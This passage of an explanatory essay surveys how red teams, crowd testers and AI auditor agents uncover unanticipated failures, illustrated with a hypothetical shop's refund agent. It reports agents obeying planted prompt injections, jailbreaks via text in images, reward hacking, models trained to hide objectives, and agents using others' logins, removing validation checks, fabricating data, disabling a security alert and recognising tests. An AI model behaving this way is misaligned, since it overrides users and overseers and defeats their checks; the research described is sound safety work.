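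The table also covers only the explanations that somebody put in it. For example, it has no column for the possibility that refunds doubled because the courier's software began marking parcels as returned when drivers collected them. That change would affect every product and many long-standing customers.

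## What do human red teams find?

Nobody at the shop thought of the courier's software, so the table had no column for it. Someone from outside the team might have thought of it, or run into its effects while using the agent. Members of a human red team test the system itself, so they see what it does instead of judging a description of it.

Human red teams' findings depend partly on their instructions. Suppose the shop gives four people a copy of its agent that moves no real money. If it asks them to obtain a refund of more than €100, they will spend their time on refunds. If it instead asks them to find anything that could harm the shop or a customer, one of them may ask the agent to email a copy of the chat to a friend, and discover that anyone can send any text to anyone from the shop's email address.

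The shop also has to decide who will do the testing, how long they get, whether they test the model alone or the whole product, and how to pay them. Before the testers start, the shop should save a dated copy of its scenario set. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a finding was a surprise, and people can easily believe they had known it all along.

### Paying people to find mistakes

*Beat the Machine* describes a game that Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost built in 2011. The game paid people to catch mistakes made by two classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The classifiers looked for hate speech and adult content so that companies could keep their advertisements off offensive web pages.

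Checking pages at random is a slow way to find what such a classifier misses. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, the hate speech it misses makes up 0.1% × 5% = 0.005% of all pages, or one in 20,000. Someone checking at random would see about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly marked as hate speech before finding one hateful page the classifier had missed.

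Attenberg and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid workers 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong, once other people had confirmed the error. At first, workers waited minutes to hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers began showing the classifier's answer immediately, workers sent in harmless pages that it had marked as offensive, because these were easier to find. Others submitted random pages and insisted the classifier was wrong.

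The researchers then created a separate task for finding offensive pages that the classifier had missed, and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. They paid the full 50 cents for an error made with high confidence and less for one made with low confidence.

The comparison was a standard check, in which student interns inspected a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the confidence score. For adult content, the classifier had mislabeled 16% of the sampled pages and more than 25% of the workers' pages. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with complete confidence, while the standard check mostly found errors on pages where the classifier was close to undecided.

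These percentages do not show which method took less work, because the workers could see the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, and the figures leave out every page they looked at and dropped. The researchers got more convincing evidence by training new models on each group's errors. A model trained on one group's errors did poorly on the other's, so the paid workers had found different kinds of errors, and these formed patterns that a model could learn.

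Researchers call a model's confident error an "unknown unknown", as in Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*. Such an error need not be a surprise, because the term depends on the model's confidence, not on what people expected. Attenberg and colleagues mention web pages that express hatred of dwarves. The company could have had these on its list while its classifier confidently passed them as harmless. In a later interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described a project closer to a search for surprises, in which financial analysts invented kinds of misconduct missing from the records of past cases.

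The shop can pay testers more for failures that aren't already on its list. If it offers €5 for every failure, a tester who discovers the late refund can submit it in 20 wordings and earn €100 without adding a scenario. The shop could instead offer €1 for showing that a listed failure is real, €50 for the first report of an unlisted one, and nothing for rewordings. Someone then has to judge what counts as new, and testers may hide promising leads from one another. Sharing the €50 among the whole team would remove the reason to hide them.

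### Prompts or a blank page

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which testers go through a list of abilities that a language model needs, such as handling negation or the order of events, and write simple tests for each. To evaluate it, the researchers gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. All had at least intermediate experience with language software. Six worked without guidance, six had short descriptions of the abilities, and six had both the descriptions and templates for producing many examples quickly.

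| Average per person | No guidance | Descriptions | Descriptions and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The descriptions alone accounted for 3.3 of the four extra bugs. The participants rated the severity of their own findings, but a new rater's totals were nearly identical. Each group had only six people, though the difference between the groups was large compared with the variation within each.

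Nearly all the people without guidance tested the same things, such as typing errors and vocabulary, so adding more people like them would probably have produced more of the same tests. Those with guidance covered every ability on the list. Together, they thought of almost all the tests the researchers had written, plus some the researchers had not considered.

A difference in tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the fault-tree experiments, in which people who saw some branches neglected the missing ones. Those people were estimating how much a drawing left out, while the CheckList participants used broad headings as starting points and could try their ideas on a working model. The shop can get some of the benefits of working both with and without headings by letting its red team start without any list on the first day, then handing out headings such as "email", "languages" and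 "timing". It should withhold the scenarios themselves and make clear that a failure counts even if it fits none of the headings, since a fixed list of harms would give people a reason to ignore such a failure.

The researchers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial product that classified text as positive or negative. The team already tested this product extensively and had fixed many bugs that customers reported. The team came up with about 30 new tests, had time to build about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about.

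Some of the tests covered abilities that the team had never considered, so any failures there were surprises. Others covered abilities that the team had considered but never tested, or had tested less thoroughly, such as negation, and failures there were mostly further cases of something the team already knew about. *Beyond Accuracy* does not count these two kinds of failure separately. The session also had no comparison group, and five hours of any concentrated testing, with researchers helping to write the code, might have found some of the same bugs.

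### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more open exercise. Six AI agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and very broad control over their own virtual computers, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents in any way they liked. The study reports 11 main cases, one of them from after the two weeks, and five more in which an attack failed. Most of the 11 are failures by the agents, but in one, an agent taught another to download research papers.

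The researchers compared their findings with a list of ten common vulnerabilities in language-model applications from OWASP, a security organisation. Five of the ten matched. They also stated what each test was meant to explore, which makes it easier to pick out the findings that nobody was looking for:

| What happened | Known kind or surprise? |
|---|---|
| An agent refused to reveal an identity number in an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it | Known: disclosure of sensitive information |
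| An agent followed rules that an outsider had planted in a shared document | Known: prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads acts as an instruction |
| Two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days | Known: unlimited use of resources |
| An agent disabled its own email program to protect an outsider's secret | Known in broad terms as an agent doing too much, but not what the test was for |
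| An agent took its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare | Probably a surprise |

Testers found the last two while testing something else. In the email case, a researcher was testing how an agent would handle a password she had asked it to keep secret. The agent never revealed the password, so it would have passed a test that checked only this. But she then asked it to delete her message, which it had no tool to do. After she had twice approved wiping its local email setup, the agent did so and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the online mailbox.

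The agent that mistook itself for a twin was taking part in an attempt to start an endless conversation, and it recovered after about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues write that this kind of confusion has no equivalent when an agent works alone, and that no common test covers it.

The endless-conversation tests began with a misunderstanding. An agent's owner saw two agents replying to each other, apparently without stopping, and panicked and shut one down. He later learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop, and the fourth attempt ran for at least nine days.

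Nobody could have seen that in a two-hour session. Longer exercises also let people build on one another's failed attempts. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded in a new conversation, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts. If the shop had stopped after the first few tries, it would have concluded that its agent could not be fooled this way.

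Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example. They were not measuring how often the failures happen and did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a rate from their cases. They also gave early, buggy software far more power than the shop gives its agent. The shop's agent cannot wipe its own email setup, but it could forward a message without checking what is in it.

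Failed attempts can also reveal weaknesses. A researcher wrote to two agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message, but they verified their decision by asking the account it described as stolen, so they would have trusted the impostor if the warning had been true.

### The model or the whole product

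A red team that only chats with a language model will find problems in the model's writing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes what Microsoft's red team learned from more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, and argues for testing the complete product as well.

In one operation, the team examined a service that used AI to process videos. An outdated video component let an attacker use an uploaded file to reach internal resources. Security specialists had known about this type of flaw for years. The developers fixed it by updating the component and isolating it from the network, and changes to the model would not have helped.

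In another operation, a model that accepted text and pictures usually refused harmful requests that were typed, but often complied when the request appeared as words in a picture. Bypassing a model's refusals was already a known kind of failure, but this difference could still surprise a team that had tested only typed messages. The shop's model might have the same weakness if customers could attach photographs of broken cups.

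The team has also looked into harms for which no standard test exists. It connected a language model to software that understands and produces speech, and showed that the combination could hold a spoken conversation designed to defraud someone. This gave the team a new kind of harm to test for, whereas the flaw in the video component was a known kind of problem in a new setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many of their findings were of each kind.

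They recommend starting from a possible harm and working back to the ways it could come about. They also have testers play ordinary users as well as attackers, including people who had lost a relative or were thinking of harming themselves. If a chatbot gives an ordinary user and an attacker the same harmful answer, they consider the ordinary user's case probably worse, because she wasn't trying to get it. At the shop, a customer with no intent to attack the agent might mention that she can't buy food until her €60 refund arrives. An agent that replies with the standard processing time would be following the policy, but could leave her without food.

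Microsoft's red team also uses software to produce and send many variations of a prompt, and relies on people for tasks such as choosing which risks to pursue and judging answers in fields like medicine. When the team tested a family of small models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, even though the later stage of training had been only in English. This is mildly reassuring for a shop with Polish customers, but the finding concerns refusals of harmful requests and does not show that an agent will apply a 30-day deadline correctly in Polish.

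### Who takes part

Attenberg and colleagues used untrained members of the public, while the testers in *Agents of Chaos* were all AI researchers. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) groups user tests by who carries them out: a company's own staff, a crowd the company hires, or outsiders working independently.

Staff know things that would take outsiders weeks to discover, such as which alerts nobody reads. They also share the assumptions behind the list of failure scenarios. A returns clerk may never try to send a chat to a stranger because she thinks of the agent as a returns tool. Hired crowd workers do not have her habits, but they test what the shop pays them to test. Independent outsiders can pursue a problem that the company would prefer to leave alone.

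People without technical training can investigate how a system behaves as a whole, as well as report single mistakes. Lam and colleagues introduced such investigations, called end-user audits, in 2022. In *MonitrLLM*'s (2026) summary of this work, these people can lead a large investigation if they have help forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and communicating their findings. Users of Lam and colleagues' tool, IndieLabel, flag possible biases and then write a report for the people who can act on them (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2022).

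This is a good reason to involve customers, but it does not show that they find more surprises than specialists do. The shop could try it on a small scale by giving five regular customers a copy of the agent and asking each to test one suspicion, for instance that the agent is less generous to people who write short, blunt messages. A customer would need to send the same request in several tones and keep the replies, because a single ungenerous reply is weak evidence.

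Public exercises bring in many more people. In 2020, the CATS4ML challenge rewarded people for finding images that AI models labelled wrongly. According to *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, the challenge's organisers wanted to find unknown unknowns before the models' users did. In 2021, Twitter invited users to look for harmful biases in its image-cropping software.

Both exercises fixed the type of failure in advance. Entrants could discover a bias that nobody at Twitter had suspected, or a kind of picture that the models regularly got wrong, but they had little reason to report anything else. Contest entrants also choose themselves. If the shop announces a prize for tricking its agent, it will attract people who enjoy arguing with chatbots, and few customers who have two orders and write "my order" without saying which.

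### Useful search or security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed industry cases and a large body of research, and found it unclear what companies and regulators meant by red-teaming. They accept that it may be valuable as a broad idea and that companies may do it well in private. But they argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of safety that protects nobody. They offer a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

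There is also good evidence for the related worry that a red team's findings depend on its members' interests. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent about a collaborator's work on forbidden topics in language models, then raised politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a newspaper owner in Hong Kong. On those subjects, the agent repeatedly broke off with an unexplained error, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to the company that supplied the model. Twenty people who didn't know of the collaborator's work could easily have spent two weeks with the agent without noticing the problem.

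Defenders of red-teaming can answer that it finds failures other tests miss. The Microsoft team behind the sentiment product had years of tests and customer complaints, and still found new bugs in an afternoon. The paid workers in *Beat the Machine* found errors in areas the standard check had barely covered.

Human red teams find real failures, such as a refund to a stranger, and that is a strong argument for red teaming even though the term has no clear definition. The lack of a definition, which Feffer and colleagues criticize, matters when a company announces that its red team found nothing serious, because two hours with six people who all test typing errors would produce the same announcement as a month with a mixed team. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who run red-teaming exercises, call for standard ways to communicate methods and findings.

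A customer therefore learns almost nothing from "we red-teamed our agent". The shop could instead write that four people, one of them a former returns clerk, spent three days testing a copy of the whole product in English and Polish, with an open brief and a bonus for anything new. It could add that they made 140 attempts and found nine failures, two of which matched nothing on the dated list. A reader could then see that nobody tested in French and that three days were too short to find failures that take a week to develop.

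## Can AI auditors find failures that nobody thought of?

The shop's four testers made 140 attempts in three days. A language model could make as many in minutes, but more attempts may not uncover more kinds of failure. Suppose the model finds that the shop's agent pays late refunds to customers who mention a funeral. If its only goal is to make the agent fail, the easiest way to succeed again is to write another request that mentions a funeral.

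### Keeping the best test of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming*, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, dealt with this problem by rewarding variety as well as failure. The software stores its tests in a grid, called an archive, with one cell for each combination of features. In the original work, the features were the kind of risk and the style of the request. The shop could use eight kinds of failure and ten kinds of situation, which makes 80 cells. The search then repeats four steps:

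1. The software picks a stored test and a cell to aim for, such as "wrong recipient" and "customer writes in Polish".
2. A language model rewrites the test to suit that cell, which researchers call mutation.
3. The agent responds to the new test.
4. A judge model compares this response with the one that the cell's current test produced, and the software keeps whichever test led to the worse failure.

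The software compares each test only with the one in its own cell, so a dramatic overpayment cannot replace a small mistake with an email address. It can also reuse an idea from one cell in another. For example, it might turn the funeral story into a message from a widow who wants her late husband's order history sent to a new address, which raises a privacy question unrelated to late refunds.

The search can therefore find a surprising way for the agent to fail, but somebody still has to choose the rows and columns. If the shop's grid has no row for physical danger, nothing directs the search toward a customer with a sparking kettle. An empty cell is also ambiguous, because the agent may cope well there or the search may have missed a failure.

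More recent searches work on a larger scale. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Chowdhury and colleagues, who used an evolutionary search to find prompts that make openly available models behave unexpectedly. The search found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. The false claim resembles the shop agent's "empty promise" of a refund.

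### An auditor, a target and a judge

An auditor agent can conduct a whole conversation, adapting each message to the last reply. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Petri, a widely used auditing tool with three models. A person writes a short instruction, called a seed. The auditor model turns the seed into a scenario for the target, which is the model under test, and simulates everything around it, including the user, the tools and their results. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour in question, by default from 1 to 10.

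For the shop, a seed might read: "Find out whether the agent protects customers' privacy when a relative asks about an order." The auditor could invent a husband who wants to know whether his wife has already bought a coffee machine, because he plans to give her one. When the agent looks up the wife's order, the auditor writes the record that comes back. If the agent reveals what she bought, the husband can ask where the parcel is going, and the auditor may discover that the agent also gives out addresses, which were not in the seed.

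Because the auditor makes up the tool results, it can also invent a situation that the shop's software would never produce. Before adding a failure to the scenario set, the team should reproduce it on a copy of the real agent connected to a copy of the real order system.

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour, works out what it would look like, generates many scenarios that might provoke it, runs them and grades the results. Slater and colleagues explain that researchers built Petri for exploration and later extended it to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Any rate from such a tool applies to the scenarios it generated, which may be very different from the messages the shop normally receives.

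Petri is more useful for finding surprises, partly because its judge can look for more than the behaviour in the seed. In Petri's first version, the judge also scored how bizarre a conversation was, so it could flag something odd that nobody had described in advance. A person still has to read the transcript and decide whether it matters.

### Asking what changed

When the shop replaces its model, it can ask how the new version differs from the old one without first listing what might have gone wrong. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built software that does this in five steps:

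1. It groups a large collection of prompts by topic and has both versions answer the same prompts.
2. It sets some of the prompts in each topic aside. A language model reads pairs of answers to the others, typically 20 pairs, and writes a statement of how the two versions differ.
3. Another model receives this statement and an answer to one of the prompts set aside. Without knowing which version wrote the answer, it scores which version the answer fits better.
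4. The software keeps the statement only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would.
5. A language model summarises the surviving statements.

Suppose the statement for damaged goods is "The new version offers money before it asks for a photo." If another model can use that sentence to tell the versions apart on unseen requests, the difference is probably real, and the team has found it without anyone suspecting it beforehand.

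The fourth step needs a correction because the software tests so many statements. With 135 statements and the usual 5% threshold, almost seven would pass by chance if the versions were identical. Pope and colleagues instead set a 5% limit on the expected share of passing statements that are false.

To test whether the software finds real differences, the researchers planted some. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite an extra instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran this comparison four times for each persona, for a total of 144 runs. In every run, the software identified the persona from at least one topic other than the persona's own, and on average it did so from 65% of those topics. Given one answer from each version, the scores ordered them correctly about 94% of the time within the topic that had produced the statement,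 and 88% of the time in other topics.

These differences were fairly easy to find because Pope and colleagues had chosen personas that show up clearly in free-form answers, and an explicit instruction to adopt a persona affects almost everything a model writes. Real changes were harder to detect. When the researchers compared a Llama model with a version that its developers had trained further on another model's reasoning, 108 of 135 statements passed on one set of prompts, but accuracy at putting answers in order fell to 74%. For a narrower change, which edited particular facts in a model, an average of 41 statements passed and accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

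The method finds differences between the old and new models, but people have to decide which ones are harmful. For example, a more formal tone might please the shop's owner. The method also misses any failure that both models share. If both pay refunds on day 47, the software will report no difference. And if none of the prompts mentions a recalled product, the method will miss a change in how the agent handles recalls.

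### Tests that people and models write together

A person can also work alongside the model that writes the tests. In 2022, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of the creators of the CheckList method, and Scott Lundberg built a tool called AdaTest. The tester writes a few examples on a topic, and a language model proposes many similar ones. The tool runs these on the system under test and lists the most likely failures first. The tester keeps the real failures, corrects the language model's mistakes and groups the results into new topics. The language model then uses this feedback to propose more tests.

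In experiments on eight tasks, Ribeiro and Lundberg found that expert and non-expert users were five to ten times as effective at finding bugs with AdaTest as with existing approaches, though many of those bugs may be examples of one problem. In a 2023 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, people used an extended version, AdaTest++, to audit two commercial language models. They found failures in 26 topics, including some that earlier audits had rarely reported.

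Weaver, which Chenyang Yang and colleagues also introduced in 2023, helps testers earlier, when they are choosing what to test. It uses a language model to map ideas related to the subject, then recommends a varied selection of them. For "refund", it might suggest gifts, customs duty, shared accounts and a customer's death. The tester picks the ones that matter and can ask for more ideas related to any of them. In the user study, both experts and non-experts identified more concepts worth testing, and more varied ones, with Weaver than without it. Together, they found over 200 tests that ChatGPT failed when judging whether a text supported or opposed a claim.

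The models in these studies are now old, and a current one would probably make better suggestions. Dividing the work between a model and an engineer still makes sense. The model can suggest cases she has overlooked, such as a customer's death, and she can tell it that customs duty rarely comes up because the shop ships only within the EU.

### Hiding a fault and looking for it

Nobody can count the natural failures that an auditor missed, so researchers plant failures and see how many it finds. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested human auditors this way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of pleasing the system that had scored its answers during training, including by exploiting that system's flaws. Four teams then investigated the model in a blind auditing game, without knowing its objective. Techzine's *Anthropic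 unveils audit agents to detect AI misalignment* reports that three of the four found it, using methods that included studying the model's internal activity and its training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. The game shows that such an audit can succeed, but one objective and four teams are too few to reliably estimate how often it would.

Anthropic later built AI agents for the same kind of work. Techzine reports that the agents exposed a larger share of hidden behaviours when several were combined, up to 42%, and that they struggled most with subtle behaviours and ones that appear only in a particular context.

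In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They began with 14 behaviours, such as flattery, giving in to users who are wrong, inventing citations and secretly favouring one country. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour, for a total of 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

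The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model in each run until it had written about 25,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools, so each overall rate below comes from 896 runs.

| What the auditor could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
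|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus 50 conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool with which a second model writes and runs a varied batch of prompts (best of three versions) | 58.0% |

The best results came from having a second model produce a varied batch of prompts. All three prompting techniques passed 50% this way, but the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat (34.5–35.0%) when the auditor had to write every prompt itself.

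Some tools made the auditor perform worse, even when they could reveal useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate useful results from noise, or had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. A buyer should therefore judge an auditing tool by the failures that its staff or auditor agent find with it, not only by a demonstration in which the tool produces a revealing transcript.

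The methods' relative performance also varies by behaviour, which the overall rates don't show. With access to Petri's conversations, the auditor detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it detected a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it. A team that dropped Petri because of its lower average would be less likely to detect the deference.

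### Are planted failures easier to find?

AuditBench is easier than real auditing in several ways. The auditor knows that the model has a planted behaviour, while the shop doesn't know whether its agent has any serious fault left. The auditor also gets ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without penalty. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten, and might well give up before reaching the right one. Sheshadri and colleagues had also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the tools may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar faults.

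How well these tools work depends heavily on how the fault got into the model. On models trained with documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own fault can repeat parts of them. The gains from such tools were modest on models trained with example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also had the stricter training against confessing. The shop's agent was never trained on documents saying that it ignores refund deadlines, so the lower figures are probably a better guide for the shop.

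Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to hide their behaviour, while an agent that wrongly pays late refunds will openly pay anyone who asks on day 47. Some natural failures are common enough to appear within a day of ordinary use. But others are rare, depend on unusual combinations of circumstances, or are mixed up with many other small faults.

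Whatever the training method, somebody has to think of a fault before planting it, so the test cannot include a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. Auditors may find such failures less often. The test can still fairly measure whether an auditor can surprise the people who use it, by checking whether it finds faults that its instructions did not mention.

### A fault that a model learns too quickly

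A team may suspect a behaviour without knowing what sets it off. Kane and colleagues developed a test for this situation, called limited-parameter finetuning. They train the model further on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small, randomly chosen fraction of its adjustable parameters. If the model already has the behaviour hidden somewhere, it should need less training to show it openly. The researchers compare the result with training that can change all of these parameters:

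R = (behaviour score with a fraction of the parameters) ÷ (behaviour score with all of them)

An R close to 1 means that the small fraction of parameters was almost enough to learn the behaviour. The size of the fraction matters because any model will learn the behaviour with too many parameters, and none will with too few. Fractions between 3% and 25% usually worked.

The first test of limited training used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a planted fault that appeared only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard ways of probing a model could not distinguish these models from similar ones without the fault. Limited training distinguished all five, although the difference was harder to see for a model that skipped part of its task.

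The method also worked on seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, using examples related to the planted behaviour but not identical to it. This trial was easier because the researchers had picked models that showed the planted behaviour clearly.

The evidence from natural behaviours is more interesting because nobody planted them. Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model, tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Teaching it to do so openly required training a smaller share of its parameters than in two comparison models. For the Qwen model that falsely claimed to have run code, training 5% of the parameters gave an R of 0.64. R was 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the two behaviours that the earlier search had failed to provoke.

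With this method, a team does not have to guess the condition of use, which is often the hardest part of a scenario to imagine, but it must already have thought of the behaviour. The method also requires permission to train the model, so the shop could use it only if the model's supplier offered that service. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### What the auditor knows

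An auditor's results also depend on what people give it to read. Slater and colleagues tested this by having Petri audit coding agents for three behaviours, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. Each of the four auditor-target pairs normally had 20 conversations per behaviour and condition, which three other models judged. The effects were clearest for reward hacking, in which an agent given an impossible coding task uses an unintended workaround to make the task look finished.

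| What the auditor received | Reward-hacking score, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| A real codebase, to make its scenarios more realistic | Fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another; the other two were at the bottom of the scale with or without it |
| Records of the target taking a related benchmark, with a summary of the benchmark | Rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 |
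| Only the summary of the benchmark | Rose almost as much |

Neither resource consistently affected the other two behaviours: following harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wanted a bad change to the code. The drop with a codebase recurred in three of the four pairs when the researchers used a different scenario and other codebases, but the rise did not recur when they framed reward hacking differently.

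For the pair whose score rose from 1.7 to 6.1, a developer who ran only the standard audit would have seen 1.7 and might have concluded that the target rarely cheats. The target was capable of much worse, but the auditor had not created the right conditions. A low score can therefore mean either that the target behaves well or that the auditor is not very good at eliciting bad behavior.

The summary probably helped because it explained what kind of task makes a model likely to cheat. Such a summary is useful when a team wants to examine a failure it already knows about. The result is less encouraging for finding failures nobody has thought of, since the auditor did much better when given a description of the failure.

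Slater and colleagues suggest that a codebase might limit the auditor to one setting and leave it less freedom to invent. Similarly, if the shop shows the auditor 200 real order records, the simulated customers will buy kettles and lamps at plausible prices, but the auditor may stop inventing the odd situations that cause failures. The shop could test this by running half of the audits with the records and half without them.

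Some audits produced low scores, or no scores, for reasons unrelated to the target. In one conversation, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so there was nothing to judge and the target got the lowest score. When GPT-5.6 Sol, as auditor, looked for harmful compliance without a codebase, its requests set off a cybersecurity safeguard, and the researchers had to exclude its results for that behaviour. Their first choice of judge, Claude Sonnet 5, refused too often to be useful. The shop should count audits that didn't run properly separately from those that the agent passed.

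### Do auditors share their designers' blind spots?

AI auditors can miss failures that nobody thought of, because people write the seed instructions they start from. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with its 106 default seeds and attribute its mediocre result partly to them. The seeds covered a fairly narrow range of scenarios, mostly opportunities for serious sabotage, and were not meant to cover every kind of worrying behaviour. An auditor that spends its time giving the shop's agent chances to sabotage the company will probably miss an error such as refunding the wrong half of a tea set.

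The judge can also miss failures. Suppose the shop's policy says "30 days" in one place and "30 days from delivery" in another. The agent counts from the order date, and the judge, which runs on the same model, interprets the policy the same way and passes every conversation. Slater and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing judges from different model families than their auditors and targets. The three judges agreed moderately well on behaviour. The shop should also have the returns desk grade a sample of conversations, since models from different companies may still share a misreading that a returns clerk would catch.

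The trials used to score auditors are not fully independent either. Kai Fronsdal, Petri's lead developer, also co-wrote *AuditBench*. This is normal in a small field, but it means some of the same people have shaped both the search and the faults others use to score it.

Developers have tried to get around their own blind spots by letting outsiders test their models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house evaluations on each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic's tests focused on tendencies such as flattery, whistleblowing and self-preservation, and on the ability to undermine safety evaluations. An exchange like this exposes a model to tests that its developer didn't design. However, if both companies worry about the same things, they will share blind spots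 that the exchange can't reveal.

In November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations to see what they lack. This addresses the problem more directly than running more tests would, because it examines the list of failures being tested for. The reports have yet to appear.

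The shop could do a simple version of this by asking a returns clerk, someone from the courier company and a regular customer to write seeds without seeing one another's seeds or the scenario set. A few seeds, such as "Be a customer who has bought a gift and keeps changing her mind," should name no failure.

### What OpenAI's auditors found

In *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, OpenAI describes three approaches, one of which uses AI auditors. It runs fixed tests for known problems, such as agents that exceed their permissions or mislead users about an obstacle. It also observes how models behave during training and in use. In the third approach, which OpenAI calls adversarial auditing, AI agents try to draw misbehaviour out of its models.

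HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of a report by ITmedia, gives examples of what the auditors found. Models used another person's login details to complete a task, removed validation checks that were holding up their work, and made up substitute data without telling the user. Observation led to a different sort of discovery, that an agent had disabled a security alert after a user inside OpenAI told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent had decided that the instruction also applied to monitoring notifications.

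The auditors' discoveries show that the models can do these things. It is unclear from the summary whether OpenAI's staff had already imagined them. A safety team could easily have listed the use of someone else's login as a possible failure. The Slack case is more likely to have surprised them, because the agent applied an innocent instruction too broadly and the problem was found by watching real work.

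Neither HeadTopics nor РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the same post, treats the auditors' results as a measure of how often models misbehave in use. РБК-Україна adds that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. The reason is easier to see with some arithmetic. For one kind of situation:

failures per conversation = (share of conversations in which the situation arises) × (chance of failure when it does)

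Suppose an auditor has 40 conversations with the shop's agent in which the courier's tracking service is down, and the agent makes up a delivery date in 12 of them (30%). If the service is down for one conversation in 50, the agent makes up a date in 0.6% of all conversations. If it is down for one in 5,000, the figure is 0.006%. The auditor created the breakdown itself, so its transcripts can't show how often the service is down in real use.

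The 30% may also be too high, because an auditor that adapts to the agent's replies will keep pushing until the agent fails, and most customers won't. It could instead be too low if the agent recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that the model recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

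The shop can add the invented delivery date to its scenario set straight away. To decide how urgent the repair is, it has to count from its own records how often the tracking service was down while customers were asking about their parcels.

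## What does real use reveal that other tests miss?

The shop's records can show how often the tracking service fails. They also contain conversations that no engineer, red-teamer or auditor agent would have written, from customers who only wanted to get something done. But if the agent has 200 conversations a day and a clerk spends three minutes on each, reading one day's conversations takes ten hours. Searching for words such as "refund" is quicker but finds only what somebody thought to search for.

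### Sorting conversations that nobody has labelled

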